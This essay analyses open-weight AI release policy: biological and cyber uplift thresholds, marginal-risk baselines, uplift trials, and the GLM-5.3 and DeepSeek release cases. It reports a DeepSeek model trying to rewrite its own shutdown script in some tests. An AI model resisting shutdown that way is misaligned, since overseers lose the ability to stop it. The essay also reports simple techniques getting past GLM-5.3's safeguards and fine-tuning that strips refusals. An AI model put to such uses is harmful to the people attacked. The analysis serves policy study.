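None of the biological thresholds specifies a test score. OpenAI's depends on what counts as "meaningful" uplift, and Google's is no more exact. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the experts on one biology test but scored below them on another. OpenAI judged it to be below the High threshold, which was reasonable, but others could have disagreed based on the same scores.

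SecureBio found that a pre-release OpenAI model scored 52% on a full virology test, higher than every expert who had taken it. The average expert score is 22%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already beaten all the experts. These models evidently know a great deal about laboratory problems, but an amateur would still have to carry out the work by hand, and a written test can't show how often they would succeed.

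SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the threshold for dangerous ability is better defined for cyberattacks than for biology, where risk is harder to observe, measure and understand. Testers can see whether a model breaks into a copy of a real network, but in biology they have to use harmless substitutes.

More precise descriptions of the danger would help. CSIS recommends that testers specify the harmful outcome, who is attempting it and what means they already have, which obstacle the model removes, and what human effort and physical constraints remain. A developer that did this for an open release would have to make a claim that others could check, such as that a fine-tuned copy would not help a biology graduate past a particular step. Google's phrase "low to medium resources" is much easier to interpret in the developer's favor.

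### Attackers who outspend the testers

OpenAI's testers assumed an attacker with millions of dollars, but they had to finish before the release date. Real attackers have no deadline, and thousands of people can work on the same weights and share what they find. One successful attack is enough, as the retests of tamper-resistant models showed, so testers have to find the best method before anyone else does.

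Attackers may also have resources that the testers lack. A government laboratory, for example, could train a model on classified or unpublished data about weapons. Such a laboratory has little need for a chatbot, so the greater worry is that someone well equipped shares an improved copy. Wallace and colleagues point out that even fine-tuning a model for ordinary science or security work can unintentionally give it dangerous abilities.

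This problem is worse for smaller developers than for OpenAI. A company with a modest computing budget can't test what a better-funded attacker could do with its model. Outside testers can partly make up for this, as they did for Inkling, if the company gives them enough time and lets them change the weights.

### Gains after release

What people can do with published weights improves over time. In one harmless example, Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, and by December its researchers had turned one of the small versions into CellGemma, a model that predicts how cells respond to drugs. A test of Gemma 4 in April would not have found this ability, because it came from data and training that Google added later.

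A model can also improve without further training. In OpenAI's tests, the browser was among the main reasons for the gains in biology. Wallace and colleagues expect that better scaffolds, specialised software and combinations of several models could raise scores further. Training material also improves over time. OpenAI used o3 to write faulty protocols for gpt-oss to correct, and someone repeating this at the end of 2026 could use far stronger models to write better material.

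The cyber experiments suggest, however, that specialised training and extra attempts do little for a model that is bad at managing long tasks, and a new tool helps only a model that can use it. People also have much less reason to use old weights once they can download stronger ones. An open model may therefore never cross a threshold. The risk is greatest for a model that was close to a threshold at release and fell short for a reason that tools or data can fix.

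New models can also improve faster than testers expect. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best existing models were well below the skill of expert attackers. By April 2026, according to Thinking Machines Lab, Anthropic was reporting that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Mythos Preview was a new model rather than an old one with better tools, so its results don't show how much gpt-oss itself could improve. They do mean that an attacker who wants to improve gpt-oss has much better AI assistants than OpenAI's testers had.

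Developers could estimate how much a model will improve after release by taking an open model from a year or two ago, applying the best current scaffolds, data and training methods, and comparing its scores with those from its release. The difference would roughly indicate how large a margin the next release needs. For a model with a short record, or in a field where tools are changing quickly, they would need a larger margin than this estimate.

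## The objection from marginal risk

A worst-case test estimates how much a model could help an attacker, but not how much of that help the attacker could have got elsewhere. Releasing the model adds risk only to the extent that it gives attackers help they couldn't otherwise get. A developer who ignores this may withhold a useful model and prevent very little harm.

### The case for measuring the difference

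*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) made this argument in detail. An open language model can give accurate information about potential pandemic pathogens, but so can the internet. An attacker also has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, and the difficulty of those steps, rather than a lack of information, may be what stops them. If so, controls at those later stages would protect people better than keeping a model private.

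They proposed six steps for assessing a particular kind of misuse:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
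6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven misuse studies, each on a different danger, against these steps and found six incomplete. One of the six was the hackathon study by Gopal and colleagues on the 1918 influenza virus. Kapoor and colleagues judged that it described the threat but neither estimated the existing risk nor showed what open models added to it.

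The framework doesn't always favour release. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to finding flaws in software, they judged the marginal risk low, because attackers had long had automated tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. People can tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share the tuned model with people who have no technical skill, and this had already harmed victims.

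Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study may still be correct. Their survey shows that few researchers had measured marginal risk by early 2024, not that the risk was small. The studies it covered also dealt with models much weaker than today's.

US policy took a similar line at the time. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department for a report on open weights. The department's NTIA published the report in 2024 and advised the government to monitor open weights but not yet restrict them. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that as of July 2025 no enforceable US framework dealt specifically with open-weight models, and that a statement by a senior White House adviser suggested growing support for American leadership in developing them.

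### Three baselines

Marginal risk is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Marginal risk, the difference between expected harm with and without the release, can be negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers. Nobody can observe the world both with and without the release, so at least one of the two figures is always an estimate that depends on what the assessor assumes would have happened otherwise.

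Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a severe biological attack would be 1.0% without generative AI, and that the open models already available raise it to 1.6%. A developer's new model would raise it to 1.8% if offered as a closed service, because some attackers would get past the safeguards, and to 2.0% if the weights were published. The increase attributed to publishing the weights is then 1.0 percentage point if the baseline is a world without generative AI, 0.4 if it is the existing open models, and 0.2 if it is the closed service.

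| Baseline | Chance of attack without the release | Added by publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | 1.0% | 1.0 percentage points |
| Existing open models | 1.6% | 0.4 percentage points |
| The same model as a closed service | 1.8% | 0.2 percentage points |

The same release doubles the risk, raises it by a quarter or raises it by a ninth, depending on whether it is compared with a world without generative AI, with existing open models or with a closed service. All three figures are correct. The first comparison shows how much risk AI has added overall, and the second shows whether the new model gives attackers anything they lack. A developer who intends to sell access to the model in any case needs the third, because a closed service is the alternative to publishing the weights.

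*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes an earlier policy brief that recommended comparing open models with closed ones or with older technology. Kapoor and colleagues add that a comparison with closed models should include the failures of their safeguards. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 89.6% of the novices studied reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses from the models, despite their safeguards. Such information is far from a plan for a weapon, so the figure doesn't show that closed safeguards fail for the most dangerous requests, but it suggests that the gap between open and closed access may be smaller than a developer might assume. The gap can widen later because a provider can tighten the safeguards of a closed service.

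A recent release shows how much the assessment of a model's risk can depend on whether it is compared with a world without AI or with existing open models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) accompanied the company's first open-weight model, which has 501 billion weights. Beam correctly answered 48.5% of 200 molecular biology questions, on a test where a score of 33% beats the median expert. Compared with a world without AI, releasing Beam makes a lot of expertise available. But Beam ranked only eighth among the 13 open models in the comparison, and the best scored 59.3%.

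Reflection AI compared Beam with open models and rated its effect on biological risk "Limited", meaning that Beam doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the threats beyond those from comparable open models. The molecular biology test covers routine laboratory knowledge and was only one part of the assessment. As with Inkling, comparing a model with other open models can't show that the whole group is safe.

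### Google's two baselines

Google measures its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI and considers other public models only when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

Excluding generative AI from the baseline for the thresholds has a clear advantage. If Google compared each model with the best models already available, the thresholds would rise whenever a competitor released something more dangerous. A model could then greatly help a poisoner without reaching a CCL, because other models could too. Under the current baseline, Google has to acknowledge the danger and write a safety case even if its model adds nothing to what other models can already do.

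Other models can reverse the result at the next stage, when Google assesses its deployment safeguards. Google says it will consider these adequate if they have reduced "the increase in likelihood of harm from the proposed external deployment" to an acceptable level. This increase is the marginal risk of a single deployment. If equally capable models with equally weak protection are already public, it may be close to zero, even if the new model is far above the threshold.

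The objection therefore applies more to a simple rule of withholding every model above a threshold than to Google's actual procedure. When a model reaches a CCL, Google is supposed to examine its release closely, but can still release it if the comparison with other models supports doing so. The first open model to reach a threshold has no similar open model to be compared with, so the comparison does not weaken the presumption against releasing it.

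The two stages also need different evidence. A test of how much a model helps people who otherwise have no AI shows whether it has reached a CCL, but not how much it adds to what they could do with an open model they already have. To rely on a comparison with open models, Google would have to test them too, with their safeguards removed and with equal effort. Otherwise it might overrate a competitor's model and release one that is considerably more useful to an attacker.

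### What uplift trials have found

When Kapoor and colleagues wrote, few experiments had measured uplift, and most of them had found none. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the main trials. In a 2024 study, 15 teams used either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and the models made no significant difference. A trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts also found no significant uplift. In 2025, Anthropic reported that people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as well with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

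Doing well on written tasks is different from doing well in a laboratory. The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals and equipment but no instructions.

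The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. More of the people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

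That range includes both a moderate reduction and more than a doubling. The estimate was so imprecise because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Outside forecasters also overestimated the success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists in biosecurity and virology before the results came out, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast success rates were 12% without models and 27% with them.

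Work at a computer gave a very different result. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had no AI. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

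*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, takes the two studies as a sign that models help more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This supports the objection's claim that information is not the main obstacle, since an attacker with perfect advice would still have to keep cells alive. Hong and colleagues also spared their participants the difficulties of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real novice would face more obstacles.

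### Why the 2025 trial doesn't settle the matter

A later analysis suggests that much of the trouble in the laboratory trial came from bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection before joining them. The choice requires only analysis, so one would expect a model to help with it.

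The original study counted 56 people in the model group as making the right choice because the materials they requested included the correct pieces. Many also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used both the right pieces and a method that could work. Twelve of them succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% under the original count. Some of the others might have failed at the bench anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate. But a lack of hands-on skill was clearly not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes involved, and they cope better with badly written questions.

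Other evidence suggests that the trial's results are out of date. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models' recent gains in biology are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers consider relevant to real dangers. Users are changing too. In the trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work to the model, and their only training in using models was a four-hour course. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

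The trial also covered only novices. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents can do some biological design work themselves and let an expert test far more designs than before. A trial in which beginners try to grow cells would not detect this kind of uplift.

Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both compared people who had AI with people who had none. Their results are relevant to Google's thresholds, which use the same baseline, but don't measure the marginal risk of releasing another open model. A trial of marginal risk would give one group the new model and the control group the best open model already available. The difference between the groups would usually be smaller and therefore harder to detect.

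### Ten small increases

Comparing each release with the models already available has a serious weakness. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable on its own.

Suppose a rule permits any release that raises expected harm by less than 10% over the current level. Ten developers release models one after another, each slightly more capable than the last, and each release raises expected harm by 5%. All ten comply with the rule, but expected harm rises by about 63% in total, because 1.05 to the tenth power is about 1.63.

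| Release | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 5% | 10.3% |
| 5th | 5% | 27.6% |
| 10th | 5% | 62.9% |

This happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If R₀ is the expected harm at the start and R₁ to R₁₀ are the levels after each release, the increases add up to the whole change:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₁₀ − R₉) = R₁₀ − R₀

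The rule limits the risk that each release adds, but not the total across releases. That total can grow large even if every developer acts in good faith and can truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

The example assumes that capabilities keep rising. If the ten models were equally capable, the first might add 5% and the others almost nothing, since an attacker gains little from a tenth copy of the same ability. Better defences could also lower the risk between releases. The problem is worst when open models improve quickly in small steps and defences don't keep up.

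### Fixed baselines and cumulative limits

One remedy is to compare every release with the same starting point. In the example, a 10% limit measured from the original level would permit the first release but block the second, because the second would bring the total to 10.3%. Google's thresholds already work somewhat like this, because they use a world without generative AI as the baseline, and that baseline stays the same however many models appear.

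A fixed baseline becomes harder to use over time. Hong and colleagues had to block chatbots and AI summaries in search results to create a group without AI, and four of its 76 members still reported using AI tools occasionally. In a few years, it may be difficult to find people who developed their skills without AI. A fixed baseline can also rule out a release that would do no harm. If nine dangerous models are already public, withholding a tenth that is no more capable than the others gives up its benefits without protecting anyone.

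Under a cumulative limit, regulators or developers would agree on how much added risk they could accept from all open models together, and each release would count towards that limit. With a limit of 25%, the first four releases in the example would go ahead and bring the total to 21.6%. The fifth would exceed the limit, so its developer would have to wait until better defences had lowered the total enough to allow it.

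A shared allowance for risk would need an authority that could count everyone's releases, because a company can only count its own. It would also favor the earliest developers, who would use up the allowance, perhaps on models with few benefits. An authority could charge for shares of the allowance or reserve them for the most valuable models, but it would then have to judge value as well as risk.

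Measurement is an even greater obstacle, because the small increases that accumulate are easy to miss. Suppose that 6.6% of people complete a task with the models they already have, the same rate as in the control group of the laboratory trial, and that a new model raises this rate by 5%, to 6.9%. A trial would need roughly 90,000 people in each group to detect the change reliably. No developer can run such a trial, so a rule that depends on measuring increases of 5% would in practice depend on expert guesses.

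A more practical approach would be to make two comparisons and publish both. Comparing the model with existing open models shows whether withholding it would achieve anything, and comparing it with a fixed starting point shows how much total risk has changed. If total risk is already high, the developer should demand stronger evidence before accepting that its contribution is negligible. Google makes both kinds of comparison, but its Framework has no running total and no limit at which many small increases would together stop a release.

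### Weighing the benefits

The decision to release a model depends on the benefits of openness as well as the marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework cannot determine whether a model should be released, because it has no way of weighing those benefits against the risk and doesn't count what people lose when a developer withholds the weights. Google's thresholds have the same limitation, because they measure what a model could do for an attacker, and the benefits of publishing count only through an exception.

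The severity of a possible attack doesn't by itself determine whether a model's weights should be released. Suppose that a severe attack would cost $1 trillion, though money is a poor measure of mass death, and that publishing a model raises the yearly chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. The expected cost is $1 billion a year, and a widely used model might well be worth more than that. But if the true increase is 1 percentage point, the expected cost is $10 billion a year, and the trials so far are much too imprecise to distinguish reliably between such small increases.

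The benefits are just as hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but they note that few studies have looked at the economic effects of advanced open-weight models. As with risk, the relevant benefit is what people gain from the published weights beyond what they would gain from a closed service or a less capable open model.

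Use by defenders is the benefit most likely to reduce the risk itself. In cybersecurity, an ability that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps the software's owner find and repair it, and Kapoor and colleagues relied on this when they judged the marginal risk to be low. They also assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. Open weights help defenders who cannot send their code to another company, but they give attackers the same tool at the same time. A closed model can go to defenders first, as Gemini 4 Argon did. Bengio and colleagues mention Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google that reportedly helped stop an attempt in 2025 to exploit an unknown flaw.

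Defence is slower in biology than in cybersecurity. AI may speed up vaccine development and help detect outbreaks, but a new vaccine still has to go through trials and production, while a software company can sometimes release a patch within days. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Defensive benefits are therefore a weaker reason to publish a model above the biological threshold than one above the cyber threshold.

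Outside research is a stronger reason to release the weights, because some of it can't be done without them. Researchers can't always use a less capable open model instead, since the most capable models may behave differently. A developer could preserve much of the benefit to research by giving selected researchers supervised access to the weights. But the developer would then choose its own critics, and researchers without connections would probably be left out.

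The argument about power is more mixed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of them offer the chips used for advanced AI. Without open weights, most other countries would depend on foreign companies for AI. The paper adds that restrictions may push people towards unsupervised sources. That would raise the harm expected if the weights were not released, and so reduce the marginal risk of releasing them. The paper's evidence, which includes smuggled chips and employees who use chatbots their companies have banned, shows that people evade restrictions. It does not show that an attacker who cannot download a dangerous model will find an equally dangerous one elsewhere.

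Much of this benefit also comes from models that a threshold would not affect. The paper recommends open weights to poorer countries partly because those countries can run smaller versions on ordinary servers. Smaller models are more likely to be below a threshold.

A threshold rule therefore undercounts the benefits of releasing weights, but by less than the total benefits, because most people who want a private, cheap or adaptable model can use one below the threshold. The main losses fall on researchers who need to examine the most capable models and on defenders who cannot get access to a closed one. For biological weapons, where defence is slow and an error could kill many people, those losses will seldom justify publishing a model that materially adds to what attackers already have. For cyberattacks, the benefits and risks are closer to equal, and a developer could reduce the risks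 by giving defenders time to use the closed model to find and repair flaws before it publishes the weights.

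## The objection from competitors' open models

This objection holds that withholding Google's weights may protect nobody if another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. An attacker needs only one dangerous model, whoever trained it. People who want a downloadable model would build on the competitor's, and Google would lose influence over how open models develop.

Google concedes part of this objection in its Framework, where it writes that its recommended protections will effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations apply similar ones. How strong the objection is therefore depends on how soon an equally capable open model appears and whether Google's own choices affect when it does.

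### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding a closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. Evaluators at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute made similar comparisons for cyber ability in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

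| Tester | Open model | Ability | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

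The short tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a web application. The simulated attack has 32 steps on a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated attack than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not the best of its time. AISI gives these results less weight than those from the short tasks because they come from fewer tests.

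The lag has shrunk. AISI had put it at 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, compared with 4 to 7 months for the models in the table. Its testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It could also be longer, because the method counts only released models and closed developers may have stronger unreleased ones.

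AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so the lag in biology could be quite different. OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with the closed o3 on SecureBio's biology tests in 2025, which shows that an open model can come close. But OpenAI built both models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how quickly a rival could catch up.

With open models four to seven months behind, publishing the weights of a leading Google model would give attackers its abilities at once, instead of making them wait for an open developer to match it. Withholding the weights therefore protects people, but only temporarily unless open developers also withhold theirs.

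### GLM-5.3

AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close about four months later. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, it warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners helped evaluate the model during the delay. Z.ai then published the model's 320 billion weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

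Anthropic responded at the end of September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

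Findings from testers who do not sell a competing model support the claim about ability. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI safety institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

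*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it never completed the other ten. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. Code it remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the testers examined, so the test probably overstates how well it would find flaws in unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen the same thing in closed models, so this affects absolute scores more than comparisons between models.

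Anthropic's figures on safeguards are harder to interpret. According to the news agency reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said at the launch that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks. A downloaded copy keeps only the training, and Irregular's result suggests that this offers little protection. Z.ai's claim that it built several layers of protection and Anthropic's claim that attackers have little trouble with the released model can therefore both be true. The comparison with Claude is partly a comparison between open and closed release, since nobody outside Anthropic can switch off the protections on its servers.

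### The interests behind the dispute

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a capable model that customers can download for free competes with them. Restrictions on models like GLM-5.3 would help its business. The same is true of OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open models with leading cyber skills.

On the other side, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a dispute between him and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with substantial commercial interests at stake. Nvidia sells AI chips, and organisations need hardware to run their own copies of a model. Z.ai gains customers and reputation when people adopt its models.

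Z.ai argues that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools to defend themselves, and that a few closed developers should not control those tools. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack because its questions triggered the security filters of closed models. A closed developer can give vetted defenders a version with fewer filters, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon, but a small team may not know that it needs access until someone has already attacked it.

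### Signs of actual misuse

By 6 October, more than a month after the weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster.

But this is weak evidence that attackers were not using the model. Known cases of AI-assisted hacking often come from the provider of a closed model, which can see what its customers do. Anthropic, for example, has published accounts of criminals and spies using Claude. Z.ai can't see how people use downloaded copies, and a victim usually can't tell which model an attacker used. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe expects this privacy to make open models more important to criminals than restricted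 ones. Saxe says people could manage teams of hacking agents that break into networks and spread through them with only occasional supervision.

Price may matter to attackers as much as a model's capability. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who expects most attempts to fail can make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though each is less likely to get far.

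Cheaper attacks of familiar kinds would cause harm, but might not cause the severe harm that Google's thresholds are about. AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and to use AI in their defences. It is unclear from the public evidence whether a downloadable model as capable as Mythos Preview would enable much worse harm.

### DeepSeek's release policy

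On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of R1, published a 12-page summary of its policy for deciding which weights to release. The company says it remains committed to open weights. But ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that it now approves downloads and hosted services separately, so approval to launch a model online does not include approval to release its weights.

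DeepSeek assesses cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, it compares a new model with the strongest open model and with leading closed models, and assigns one of three tiers.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The ordinary safety assessment |
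| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | A "red-line" analysis, mitigations, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that documents a sufficient safety margin, and the committee's approval |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out that DeepSeek grades each area separately and ignores overall rankings. A model that is mediocre overall can therefore still be L3 in biology. DeepSeek takes its red lines, which mark unacceptable danger, from a framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework defines them by where someone deploys the model, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do.

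DeepSeek tests each model with its service-level safeguards switched off before publishing any weights. In a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. The evaluation tested for loss of control, not misuse, but for either risk, testing with the safeguards on would misrepresent how a downloaded copy behaves.

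Switching off the filters is not the same as worst-case fine-tuning. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's evaluators ask what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the mitigations available for that kind of release can make the risk acceptable. A model's inclinations are useful evidence for a hosted service but offer little reassurance for published weights, because a few training examples can change them. If DeepSeek gave a model credit for refusing to help with an attack, it would make the mistake that OpenAI avoided with gpt-oss.

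凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek can pause the release, choose a different version or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Removing the ability is attractive to an open developer, but no existing method has stopped a determined attacker from restoring it.

Outsiders would have trouble checking DeepSeek's decisions. The company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its analysis of safety margins, though its model cards would have to state which risks it assessed and why it released the model. The committee has at least seven members from across the company, including management and product teams, and may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek also requires the people who evaluate a model to be organisationally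 independent of those who release it. This arrangement resembles Google's, in which the developer decides whether it has met its own standard.

The policy's status is uncertain. On 4 December, the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report based on saved copies. A day later, ChinaTechNews still described the policy as current and didn't mention the removal. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy, or only taken the document down to revise it. Until the company explains, the policy's tiers are better evidence of what a leading open developer considered reasonable than of what DeepSeek will do.

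### Relative tiers and absolute thresholds

DeepSeek's tiers change with what other companies have released, while Google's thresholds are measured against a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

| Model | Under DeepSeek's tiers | Under Google's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, and weaker than the best open model | L1, ordinary release | Below the CCL, free to publish |
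| Harmless, but level with the best closed models | L3, needs a documented margin | Below the CCL, free to publish |
| Dangerous, but weaker than the best open model | L1, ordinary release | At the CCL, must satisfy the deployment and security conditions |
| Dangerous, and level with the best closed models | L3, needs a documented margin | At the CCL, must satisfy the deployment and security conditions |

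DeepSeek is stricter than Google with a harmless model that leads its field. The extra work is modest, since such a model should fall well below the capability threshold, and it protects against a threshold set too high. Google is stricter with a dangerous model that is less capable than an existing open model, although it can then argue that the release adds little to what is already public.

DeepSeek's approach is easier to apply. Its testers can run the same tests on several models and rank them, without deciding what score would mean a model could help an amateur build a weapon. But a ranking only shows which models are more dangerous than others. The red lines are the only absolute standard in DeepSeek's policy, and they apply only from L2 upwards, so the policy relies on the ordinary assessment to catch a dangerous L1 model.

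Another weakness of the boundary between L2 and L3 is that DeepSeek compares its model with closed models, whose providers can filter requests and ban users. For open weights, the important comparison is with what attackers can actually get. Suppose Anthropic launches a closed model with excellent cyber skills and good safeguards. A slightly less capable open model would then be only L2, but it could still give attackers far more than they had before, because they could not freely use Anthropic's.

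### Leaders and followers

The objection from competitors' open models is weak for the first developer to publish weights at a dangerous level of ability, because no equivalent open model exists yet. Until that release, attackers can get the ability only through closed services or theft. Once anyone can download it, a second model of the same kind adds much less risk, so the objection is strong for developers who release later.

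A leading developer can still argue that its rivals are a few months behind and will publish their model weights anyway. Each rival can likewise predict that the leader will publish, and they may all turn out to be right only because they all acted on the prediction. This prediction is a poor excuse for a developer whose own decision helps make it true.

Rules that refer to other companies' models can have the same effect without anyone making a forecast. For example, the best open model might score 60 on a test of cyber ability and the best closed model 75, while DeepSeek has an unreleased model that scores 80.

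1. DeepSeek's model is L3, so the company needs to document a safety margin before it can publish the weights.
2. Google launches a closed model that scores 85, with strong safeguards. DeepSeek's model has not changed, but it is now L2.
3. DeepSeek's committee accepts the red-line analysis and mitigations, and the company publishes the weights.
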